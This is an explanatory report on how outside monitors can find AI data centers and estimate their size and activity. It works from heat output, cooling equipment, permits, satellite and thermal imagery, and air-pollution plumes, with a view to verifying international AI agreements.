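# How visible large-scale computation is to rival monitors

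## Why large-scale computation gives off detectable heat

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have run data centers for decades to host websites, store files and process payments. The ones they now build to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems are far larger, and the biggest draw as much electricity as a city. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and outsiders can often detect the heat or the machinery that removes it. How much outsiders can learn this way matters to governments that worry about a rival's AI projects and to anyone who wants an international agreement on AI, whose parties would need a way to check on each other.

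### The energy balance

The electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, because its product is a pattern of signals that holds negligible energy. Even the energy that drives its fans becomes heat as the air they push slows down. Most industrial machines, by contrast, put some of their energy into their product. A pump raises water, for example, and a smelter stores chemical energy in metal. Uptime Institute's *Heat reuse* (2023), a primer for data center managers, states that "virtually all" of the electricity computers use turns into heat. EPRI (2024), the research institute of the American power industry, adds that operators have to remove the heat all year round, typically with refrigeration. Today's chips give off so much more heat than the physical minimum for computation that this minimum has no bearing on what a monitor can detect.

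Power, heat and computing capacity therefore rise and fall together. Someone who can estimate one, and who knows roughly what chips are in use, can work out the other two.

IT power is the electric power that the computing equipment itself draws, usually given in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, for large sites. A site also uses electricity for chillers, pumps and lighting and loses some in its own wiring, and all of this turns into heat too. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole facility's power divided by its IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.3 uses 30 MW of overhead for every 100 MW of computing. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI data centers, defines the unit in its *Methodology* handbook as 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit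 operations per second, the chip's theoretical peak.

### From chips to megawatts

Take a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), that was the size of the leading data centers in mid-2024. Allow about 1 kilowatt (kW) for each chip and its share of the surrounding electronics:

100,000 × 1 kW = 100 MW of IT power

100 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 = 120 to 140 MW of heat

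Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 to 1.4 when it has no better evidence, using the low end for giants such as Google and Amazon and the high end for everyone else. These are peak values, which compare the power capacity of the whole facility with that of its computers. Yearly averages are lower because cooling takes less power outside the hot months. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025.

The figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent is good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates. An H100 chip alone draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.14 to cover the switches and management machines between servers, which would bring an H100 to about 1.2 kW. Those factors come from a newer Nvidia system, so they fit the H100 only loosely. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a site full of them needs less than 1 kW for each H100-equivalent.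 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, uses the same figure, giving about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The same arithmetic gives the minimum energy for a whole training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 operations. The site in the example performs at most 2 × 10^20 operations per second on 100 MW, or about two trillion per joule, so the run would need at least 14 gigawatt-hours and take six days with every chip at its peak. Real chips reach only part of their peak rate, so real runs take longer and use more energy. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose reversing the calculation by measuring the energy that reaches a site and inferring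 how many operations its computers performed. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations.

A developer could also do the same run on far fewer chips over a year. The average draw would then fall to about 1.6 MW if the chips ran at their peak rate, or perhaps 5 MW at a third of it. The total heat would hardly change, but instruments detect heat per second, which would be much lower for the slower run. Computation always gives off heat, but how conspicuous that heat is depends a good deal on how quickly the developer wants to finish.

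The average American household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day by Ostrovsky's figure, or a steady 1.2 kW. At 120 to 140 MW, the site therefore draws as much power as somewhat over 100,000 homes, or about a sixth of the city of San Diego's average draw. The data center releases its heat from a few buildings, whereas a town would spread the same heat over many square kilometres.

Like a large data center, an aluminium smelter draws a lot of power day and night. Making a tonne of aluminium takes around 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a plant that makes 75,000 tonnes a year draws about 120 MW, and many smelters are several times larger. But a smelter and a data center that draw the same power can look very different in a thermal image, because smelting cells work at more than 900 °C and data centers release their heat at much lower temperatures. *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, by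 Umland, Goetzler and colleagues, reports that the air or liquid carrying heat out of a data center is at about 20 to 70 °C, depending on the cooling system.

A small cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kW, as much as an ordinary mid-size commercial customer. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. A 100,000-chip site gives off more than a thousand times as much heat.

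### How the heat leaves the building

Designers pack AI chips tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 Nvidia processors and uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a typical cabinet in a data center without AI. Blowing air through such a cabinet can't cool it enough, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a water circuit that carries it out of the computer rooms.

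From there the heat can take two common routes into the air. One is a refrigeration machine with a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The other is an air-cooled chiller, which draws outside air straight over the refrigerator's coils. Both need a lot of air or water, because the heat is only lukewarm. To carry off 130 MW in air that warms by 10 °C, fans have to move roughly 11,000 cubic metres every second. If evaporation did all the work, it would use up some 4,700 tonnes of water a day. Equipment on that scale has to stand outdoors. (Heat can also go into the ground, a lake or a district heating network, but it has to go somewhere.)

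Koopmanschap and Barten find that cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site instead uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

A signature, in the language of monitoring, is a physical trace by which an outsider can recognise an activity. The need for power and cooling produces a whole set of them:

- Cooling plant shows up from above as rows of rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
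- A substation brings in grid power, usually on an open slab in the United States and often under a roof in China, where the cables still give it away.
- Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the walls, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- Gas turbines, where the owner makes electricity on the spot, add exhaust and more heat.
- Cooling towers use enough water for the local supply to feel it.
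- Fans and other machinery make noise that neighbours complain about.
- Construction clears land and brings in crowds: OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers on it in July 2025.

Epoch AI relies on the combination of cooling plant, generators and substation to tell a data center from a warehouse or factory, because none of these is unique to computing. Hospitals, for example, also have generators and chillers. Amazon's standard building is an exception to this pattern, since it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips and release their heat without obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less workable as chips get denser, which seems right given the physics.

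### Who watches

States have watched each other from orbit since the Cold War. In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own satellites and other sensors, which it uses to monitor a rival without the rival's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues also include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence, but the narrower sense is the relevant one for heat and cooling equipment. The capabilities of the best government satellites are secret, so public estimates of visibility are probably too low.

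Companies have sold satellite images that show details smaller than a metre since about 2000, so governments are not the only ones able to look. In the 2020s, researchers, journalists and investors began using such images to follow AI data centers. Epoch AI buys images from vendors such as Vantor and Airbus, uses free ones from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite to follow land clearing and new roofs, and makes the results public. Journalists pick up such findings quickly. Cleanview, which sells data on the construction boom, says it checked a claim by the developer Fermi America that it had completed the first stage of a data center project. Satellite images showed that no building had started to go up, and Axios and the Washington Post covered the story. This is Cleanview's account of its own success, but others could easily repeat the method.

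Some monitoring doesn't require pictures of the site. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that maps air pollution over the United States every hour in pixels of several square kilometres each. They looked for exhaust from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A single image is too noisy to show this exhaust, so they took two weeks of images at a time, rotated each one so that the wind always blew the same way, averaged them, and subtracted the city's usual pollution from before the turbines arrived. The raw method underestimated emissions by a factor of about 1.8, so they corrected the results against seven power plants with meters in their chimneys.

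A plume appeared at Colossus 2 in December 2025, at roughly 530 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour, and it averaged 870 kg per hour after February 2026. The permit for the site's permanent turbines, which have exhaust controls, implies about 47 kg per hour. The team writes that their method would not have detected a plume at that rate. They detected Colossus 2 because most of its turbines lacked those controls, and the same instrument would have missed a cleaner plant of the same size.

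### How large the sites are now

The biggest sites are now about ten times the size of the 100,000-chip example. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, first as of November 2026. The table lists the four largest sites by IT power, with computing capacity from Epoch AI. The last two columns are calculated, with heat at full load based on a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

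| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent | Heat at full load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 | 1,240–1,450 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | 1,140–1,320 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | 990–1,150 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 | 760–890 |

The ratios fall on both sides of 1 kW, which gives the rule of thumb some support. They aren't independent evidence for it, however, because Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its power and its owner's purchases. The power figures are also estimates, based mostly on visible cooling equipment and permits. Epoch AI expects four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

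The 96 sites in the database have a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts with overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in 2028 if construction keeps to plan.

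Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is missing mostly because the project concentrates on large and recent sites in the United States and hasn't finished cataloguing the others. Nothing suggests that the owners are hiding most of it. Still, a monitor who had to rule out a secret project would start with a lot of computing capacity whose location is not in any public list.

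A rival monitor needs to work out where a site is, how big it is, whether it is running and what it is for. Cleared land and rows of chillers can help establish location and size before any chips arrive. To tell whether the machines are on, the monitor needs a sign of activity, such as warmth, exhaust or current in the power lines. Purpose is harder to determine, because a watt of heat from training a model is the same as a watt from streaming films. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

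## Finding a large computing site and estimating its size

Searches for AI data centers usually start with written sources. Epoch AI gets its first hints from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other groups' lists. For example, The New York Times alerted Epoch AI's analysts to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and a firm called Aterio had reported a campus in Texas named Goodnight. Satellite images become useful once the analysts have a county or town to look at.

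### From a hint to a location

In the Mississippi case, the analysts knew that the buildings were in Madison County but had no address. They searched images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, then zoomed in and saw buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center that the analysts had already identified in Indiana. Companies tend to reuse their designs, so each confirmed site makes the next one easier to recognise. Sites also tend to be near one another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the team came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

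Electricity supply limits where monitors need to look for large computing sites. Some of the largest planned American sites are in the Midwest and the South, where, according to Epoch AI, power is easier to get. Being close to users hardly matters, because a model takes far longer to produce an answer than the answer takes to travel. A map of power lines and gas pipelines is therefore probably more useful for finding sites than a map of cities.

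If the images don't settle the location, analysts search for documents, and a permit often supplies the address. Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the generators with their ratings. Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture* reports that in January 2026 Crusoe, which is developing the Goodnight campus with Google, filed for a permit to build a 933 MW gas power plant there. Cleanview followed up the documents with satellite images. According to Cleanview's full report, *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion*, the permit also includes 173 diesel backup generators with a combined 519 MW and a plan for the grid to supply buildings 1 to 4 while buildings 5 and 6 run only on gas turbines. An observer who sized the campus by its grid connection would leave out those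 last two buildings. Relying on backup generators can also lead to an underestimate. Owners often install enough of them to carry the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that some of the largest AI data centers now have much less backup capacity.

Searching China for a large computing site without any leads would require satellite images of the whole country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China has roughly 9.3 million square kilometres of land, so covering it once would cost about $140 million at the lowest price. A government could afford that, and would have its own satellites anyway, but a research group could not. According to the same study, such images are also poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because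 recent ones are hard to get, clouds can block the view, and many of the buildings look too generic.

Free images from Sentinel-2 are detailed enough to date the main stages of a site's construction. Their pixels are ten metres wide, so a cleared site of one square kilometre covers 10,000 of them, but a backup generator the size of a shipping container fills less than half of one.

Once the analysts find a candidate site, they buy sharper images and look for external cooling, rows of backup generators and a substation. Images with 50-centimetre pixels are enough for most of this, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but counting the small fans on an air-cooled chiller takes pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller. Its study also describes how to avoid misidentifying what the images show. A large building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse.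 Backup generators, unlike chillers, have no fans on top. A substation usually has visible transformers, though in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates it may be entirely indoors, and a substation next to a data center may serve a different customer. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, so only their cooling towers are visible.

### How much this method has found

The share of the world's AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's database has risen quickly. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered, a share Epoch AI gives as about 15 percent. By September 2026 the share was 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The current estimate, dated December 3, 2026, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.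 The interval is wide partly because the sites' capacity is estimated from models and the world total is estimated from a separate database of chip sales.

Much of the rise presumably came from searching more places, since the method stayed broadly the same. Epoch AI also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, so a group that wanted a complete list could find more.

The 46 percent is not a rival monitor's chance of detecting a site, because most of these owners wanted customers, investors or permits and so had announced their sites or filed papers about them. A monitor would have to find an unannounced project by other means. Permits are also less dependable abroad, because publication rules vary even more between countries than within the United States. Still, the method has worked in China at least once. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia,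 has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### From fans to megawatts

Once the analysts have a location, they count cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained why in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*: the team wants to know a site's power but often has little information about it, and from power it can estimate computing capacity and cost. The formula is short:

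IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity from a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up, all of which an analyst can read off a sharp image. The cooling overhead accounts for power supplies and lighting, whose heat the same equipment has to remove.

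A building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and every fan is 5.5 metres across. For these 14 fans the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the capacity in another form, as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute make one cooling tower ton, and one such ton is 4,396 watts:

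144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which is impressive for an estimate based on counting fans in a photograph. But the convention assumes that the water cools by about 5.6 °C as it passes through the tower. If it cooled by 8 °C, the same flow would remove roughly 300 MW of heat.

The match therefore supports the model's estimate of the towers' nominal size, but it doesn't show how much power the computers use. Epoch AI's usual peak PUE for Google is 1.2, and the cooling overhead should lie between 1 and that figure, so the building's IT power would be 175 to 210 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database's page for the campus, lists only 79 MW for each of the three finished buildings. Epoch AI also uses 79 MW per building at another Google campus, where the second and third buildings have seven towers each. Spare towers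 and a margin for hot days may explain some of the gap. Someone who applied the formula alone would have put the computers' power at more than twice the published estimate.

The last step is to convert megawatts to computing capacity, which depends on which chips the site uses. Sometimes the owner has disclosed this, but usually Epoch AI infers it from what the company has bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It then divides the site's IT power by the power one chip uses, including that chip's share of the power for the surrounding electronics. The Omaha campus shows how much the result depends on the generation of chip. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two figures.

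| Omaha building | In operation | IT power added (MW) | H100-equivalents added | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The fifth building should have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power, though the two would look much alike from above. The rule of thumb of 1 kW per H100-equivalent overestimates the first building's capacity by a factor of two and would underestimate the fifth's by a factor of five, so a monitor who relies on it needs to revise it every year or so.

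### How far off the estimates can be

Depending on how the operator runs it, a cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or only half as much. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was very close. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But the team had used the reference data to tune the model, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new sites.

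Given Epoch AI's expected margin of a factor of 1.4, a site estimated at 100 MW has a four-in-five chance of being between 71 and 140 MW. If a treaty capped sites at 100 MW, a monitor would need an estimate of around 140 MW to be fairly sure of a violation, so sites moderately over the limit would go unchallenged.

Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Both types look like round openings in a box from above, but a cooling tower's fan removes much more heat than a condenser fan of the same size, because the tower evaporates water while the condenser blows air over a dry coil. This mistake was easy to notice because the estimate was absurdly high, but one that produced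 a believable number would be harder to catch.

The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Meta's Prometheus is also hard to estimate, because it combines weatherproof tents, rented space and conventional data halls. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI's estimate for it uses land use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of the cooling equipment. Deciding which buildings belong to such a campus also takes judgment. Epoch AI treats buildings that share an owner or operator as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them.

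Independent evidence reduces the risk of a large error. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power per building, some based on reports of the site's power and others on its cooling equipment and chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and the team settled on 147 MW. Crusoe, which also developed that site, had published the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report, which few secretive owners would do.

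### Checking owners' claims against images

Satellite images are most useful for checking a claim that someone has already made about a site. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, an Emirati company, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with free satellite images. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which supports the claim that the company had broken ground.

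In April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that the foundations didn't yet reach the eastern end of the building. Images from late May and June show that the base was still unfinished, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The company first promised an opening in the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

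The archive also contains an image of the site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showing two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. These were early signs of a data center, but at the time nobody without inside knowledge could have distinguished them from preparations for a housing estate like the one going up next door.

At Colossus, the older of Elon Musk's two large data centers in Memphis, images helped establish the power supply. The local utility had published a picture marking two substations, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A later image shows a third substation about as big as the planned one, which suggests that it could also supply 150 MW. The utility supported this estimate in May 2025, when it said that the site was receiving 150 MW and would receive another 150 MW in the autumn. Comparing sizes worked here because the utility had published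 the capacity of a similar substation a few hundred metres away.

Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the same site range from about 200 to 500 MW, against an expected capacity of 300 MW. The site uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to identify each cooling unit's type correctly before counting them. An analyst with only this range couldn't tell whether the site was medium-sized or among the largest of its time.

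The turbines at Colossus were easier to count. The owner had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the owner began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Local campaigners made the original discovery by sending up an aircraft, but the Federation of American Scientists argues that satellite images would have worked as well. That seems right for objects of this size, if someone has a reason to order the image.

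Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type and their power use from images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that cameras can't see chips but defends using images to follow construction and make broad estimates of capacity. It adds that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of equipment will stand. Most power estimates since then have been accurate to within tens of percent, which supports the Federation's position. Heim and Pilz still have a point about chips, as the Omaha buildings illustrate.

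### The smallest site that satellites find

All of these cases concern very large sites. The Federation of American Scientists studies only data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that its search misses many sites below 100 MW. Smaller sites could matter if a developer can do something dangerous with less computing.

Koopmanschap and Barten try to establish the detection floor, the smallest facility that a given method finds reliably. They start from facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Their argument depends on how unusual the cooling equipment would look among ordinary buildings, which they assess using American survey data from 2018.

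| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | As in the next row, but ten times the scale | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones | Mostly |
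| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space | Doubtful |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings | No |

A 10 MW computing site can stand out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a small building. The computers need only about 2,000 square metres, the area of a supermarket, and buildings that small seldom have such a row. The site no longer stands out if the owner puts the same computers in a corner of a big factory, since nearly half of the largest buildings have towers anyway. An owner might do that simply because the building was available. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from an angle, but these also show only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them.

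The only empirical support for the 10 MW figure comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier is a program that sorts images into data centers and other buildings. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten report neither how many sites Clymer tested nor how often the program wrongly flagged other buildings. The sample size matters because even a program that finds every one of *n* sites in a test could still miss up to about 3/*n* of all large sites, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is about 26 percent for 10 sites (where 3/*n* is slightly too high), 10 percent for 30 sites and 3 percent for 100.

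Four misses do not prove that smaller sites are invisible, because a program that finds half of them would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection threshold could lie anywhere in that gap. The 10 MW figure comes partly from the engineering argument about cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public study reflects.

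Recognising a data center is also different from finding one, because a classifier can only judge the images it receives, and someone has to supply a recent, cloudless picture of the right place. This may be why the classifier's minimum size is so much lower than the 50 to 100 MW at which people who search for sites feel comfortable.

As chips improve, a site that draws too few megawatts for monitors to detect can hold more computing. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for the last Omaha building, a 10 MW site would hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A monitor that didn't improve its methods would therefore miss more computing each year, even if owners made no effort to hide it.

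### False alarms

A search can miss a real data center (a false negative) or flag a building that isn't one (a false positive). False positives are the bigger practical problem for a search that covers a whole country, because other buildings vastly outnumber data centers.

Suppose that a country has a million buildings large enough to check, and that ten of them are undeclared AI data centers. Suppose also that a classifier finds all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, and the false-positive rate is probably generous. The monitor gets about 1,000 false alarms along with the ten real sites:

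share of alarms that are real = 10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

A program that correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent buildings is therefore wrong about 99 percent of the buildings it flags. To cut the false alarms to ten, it could flag at most one innocent building in 100,000.

Checking each building in a recent high-resolution image would help rule out false matches. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of such an image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so images of all 1,010 buildings would cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. If an analyst then wrongly accepted one in a hundred of the false matches, about ten would remain alongside the ten real sites. That error rate is optimistic because the program picked these buildings for their resemblance to data centers, which makes them harder to rule out than the average warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify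 International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that satellites will have trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings, and that cooling is the feature most likely to help.

Some of the flagged buildings would be ordinary computing sites. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite that estimate, along with a count of 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A monitor can remove declared sites from the list using public directories of data centers, though these vary in completeness and accuracy.

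Leads improve the odds with less effort. If a tip places one hidden site in a county with 5,000 buildings, the same classifier gives five false alarms for one real site, which an analyst can sort out in an afternoon. Epoch AI did essentially this in Mississippi. Searching only land cleared in the past few years also reduces the number of false alarms. The sites that Epoch AI tracked at its launch took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so satellites pass over a project of that size many times before it is complete. This search would miss a small cluster in an existing building, because installing one requires no land clearing.

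Other kinds of evidence can shorten the list if their errors are unrelated to those of the images. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest electricity records, since a building that looks like a data center but draws little power at night is probably something else. However, a rival state's utility won't share these records without an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, points to the suppliers of specialised data center components, whose paperwork could reveal an undeclared customer. It says images are especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. In the example, inspectors with only the classifier's list would visit about a hundred buildings for every real site they found. After a second check as accurate as the one assumed above, they would visit two.

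## Telling whether a site is running from its heat and electricity

A site can look complete from above and still do no computing. Owners install cooling equipment before the last chips arrive, and a finished building may wait months for power. To learn whether the computers are on, a monitor has to detect their heat, their electricity use, or a side effect such as spinning fans.

### What a thermal camera records

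Every surface gives off radiation because of its temperature. At everyday temperatures, this radiation is strongest at wavelengths of about 10 micrometres, some twenty times longer than those of visible light. Thermal infrared imaging records the strength of this radiation in each pixel, and software converts it into a "brightness temperature." *Geological interpretation of Mount Ciremai geothermal system from remote sensing* (2015) defines this as the temperature at which a perfect radiator would emit as much energy as the sensor observed.

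A perfect radiator at absolute temperature T emits, per square metre,

E = σT⁴, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴

A perfect emitter at 27 °C (300 kelvin) radiates 459 watts per square metre, and each extra degree adds about 6 watts. Real surfaces emit less. Bare metal may emit a tenth as much as painted metal at the same temperature, and it reflects the cold sky, so a hot aluminium panel can look cold in a thermal image.

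Different satellites also give different temperatures for the same place. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) compared surface temperatures from Landsat, a series of American earth observation satellites, with brightness temperatures from GOES weather satellites over 48 cities. The Landsat figures were higher in all 48 cities at peak warming and in 44 at peak cooling. A monitor who wants to know whether a site has started up should therefore compare before-and-after images from the same sensor.

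### How much of the heat is visible

A 10 MW site that covers 2,000 square metres must shed 5,000 watts per square metre of ground, about five times the strength of noon sunlight. In *Study: Data center growth could worsen Phoenix heat*, David Sailor, a geographer at Arizona State University, puts the heat from the largest data centers at up to 6,000 watts per square metre.

If radiation had to carry all of this away, the site would become extremely hot. With surroundings at 300 kelvin, the balance would be

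σ(T⁴ − 300⁴) = 5,000 W/m², so T ≈ 557 K, or 284 °C

No data center looks like that, because fans remove the heat before the surfaces get so hot. Air rising at an average of 0.4 metres per second over the whole site, a gentle draught, carries off 5,000 watts per square metre if it warms by 10 °C. If the outer surfaces of the cooling equipment cover the entire site and are also 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they radiate an extra 64 watts per square metre. A thermal camera therefore picks up only slightly more than 1% of the heat.

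The camera sees hardly any of the rest. Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths that these sensors use, which is why satellites can see the ground at all, and the warm exhaust is nearly transparent too. Cooling towers are harder still to judge, because evaporation carries away much of the heat while keeping the wet surfaces cool. (On a cold day their moist exhaust can condense into a white plume, which an ordinary photograph will show.)

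A cooling unit's brightness in a thermal image is a poor guide to how many megawatts of heat it removes. An operator can remove the same heat with slow fans and hot coils or with fast fans and cooler ones. Thermal images are therefore better for telling which equipment is running than for measuring how much heat it removes.

Ground measurements show that the heat disperses quickly. For Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), Sailor and two colleagues mounted fast temperature sensors on cars and drove them upwind and downwind of four sites around Phoenix between June and October 2025. The sites ranged from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus. Air left the cooling equipment 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings. Downwind air was only 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average than upwind air, with a maximum difference of about 2 °C, and the team could detect the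 difference no farther than about 500 metres from the perimeter. These are air temperatures, whereas a satellite measures the temperature of roofs, roads and soil, which a passing layer of slightly warm air changes even less.

### Why night images are more useful

During the day, the sun adds as much as 1,000 watts per square metre to everything in the picture, compared with the 64 watts of extra radiation in the example. In summer, a dark roof or a car park can get hotter than the cooling equipment on the roof. At night, roofs and tarmac cool down, but the cooling units of a working data center stay warm.

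A monitor can learn little about the computers from the temperature of the roof. Designers insulate the roof, and the heat leaves through the cooling plant, so the roof's temperature depends mostly on the weather and the roofing material. A monitor should look at the cooling units and transformers instead, provided the pixels are small enough to separate them from the roof.

Several images of the same place taken at different times are better than one. The Mount Ciremai study assumes that volcanic heat varies less over time than the temperature of the surrounding ground, so it looks for places that stay warm from one image to the next. The same approach should work for a data center that runs steadily, but less well for one that runs for a few weeks and then stops.

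Most free images are taken during the day. Landsat 8 crosses the equator at about 10 a.m. local solar time (*From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress*, 2026), when the sun has been warming the roofs for hours. ECOSTRESS, a thermal instrument that NASA installed on the International Space Station in 2018, passes over a given place at varying hours, including at night.

### Satellites and drones compared

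Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 metres wide. The public files are interpolated to 30-metre pixels, which adds no thermal detail. Each satellite passes over a given place every 16 days. *HeatMat* (2026), which simulates heat in cities, puts the accuracy of Landsat's temperatures at about 3 °C. ECOSTRESS has pixels of roughly 70 metres. VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites, covers the globe daily, but its pixels are 375 metres wide, according to *Urban densification drives nocturnal warming*, LCLUC's summary of research on Indian cities.

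Commercial images can be far sharper. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-1, a satellite with thermal pixels of 3.5 metres, so a cooling unit the size of a shipping container covers two or three pixels.

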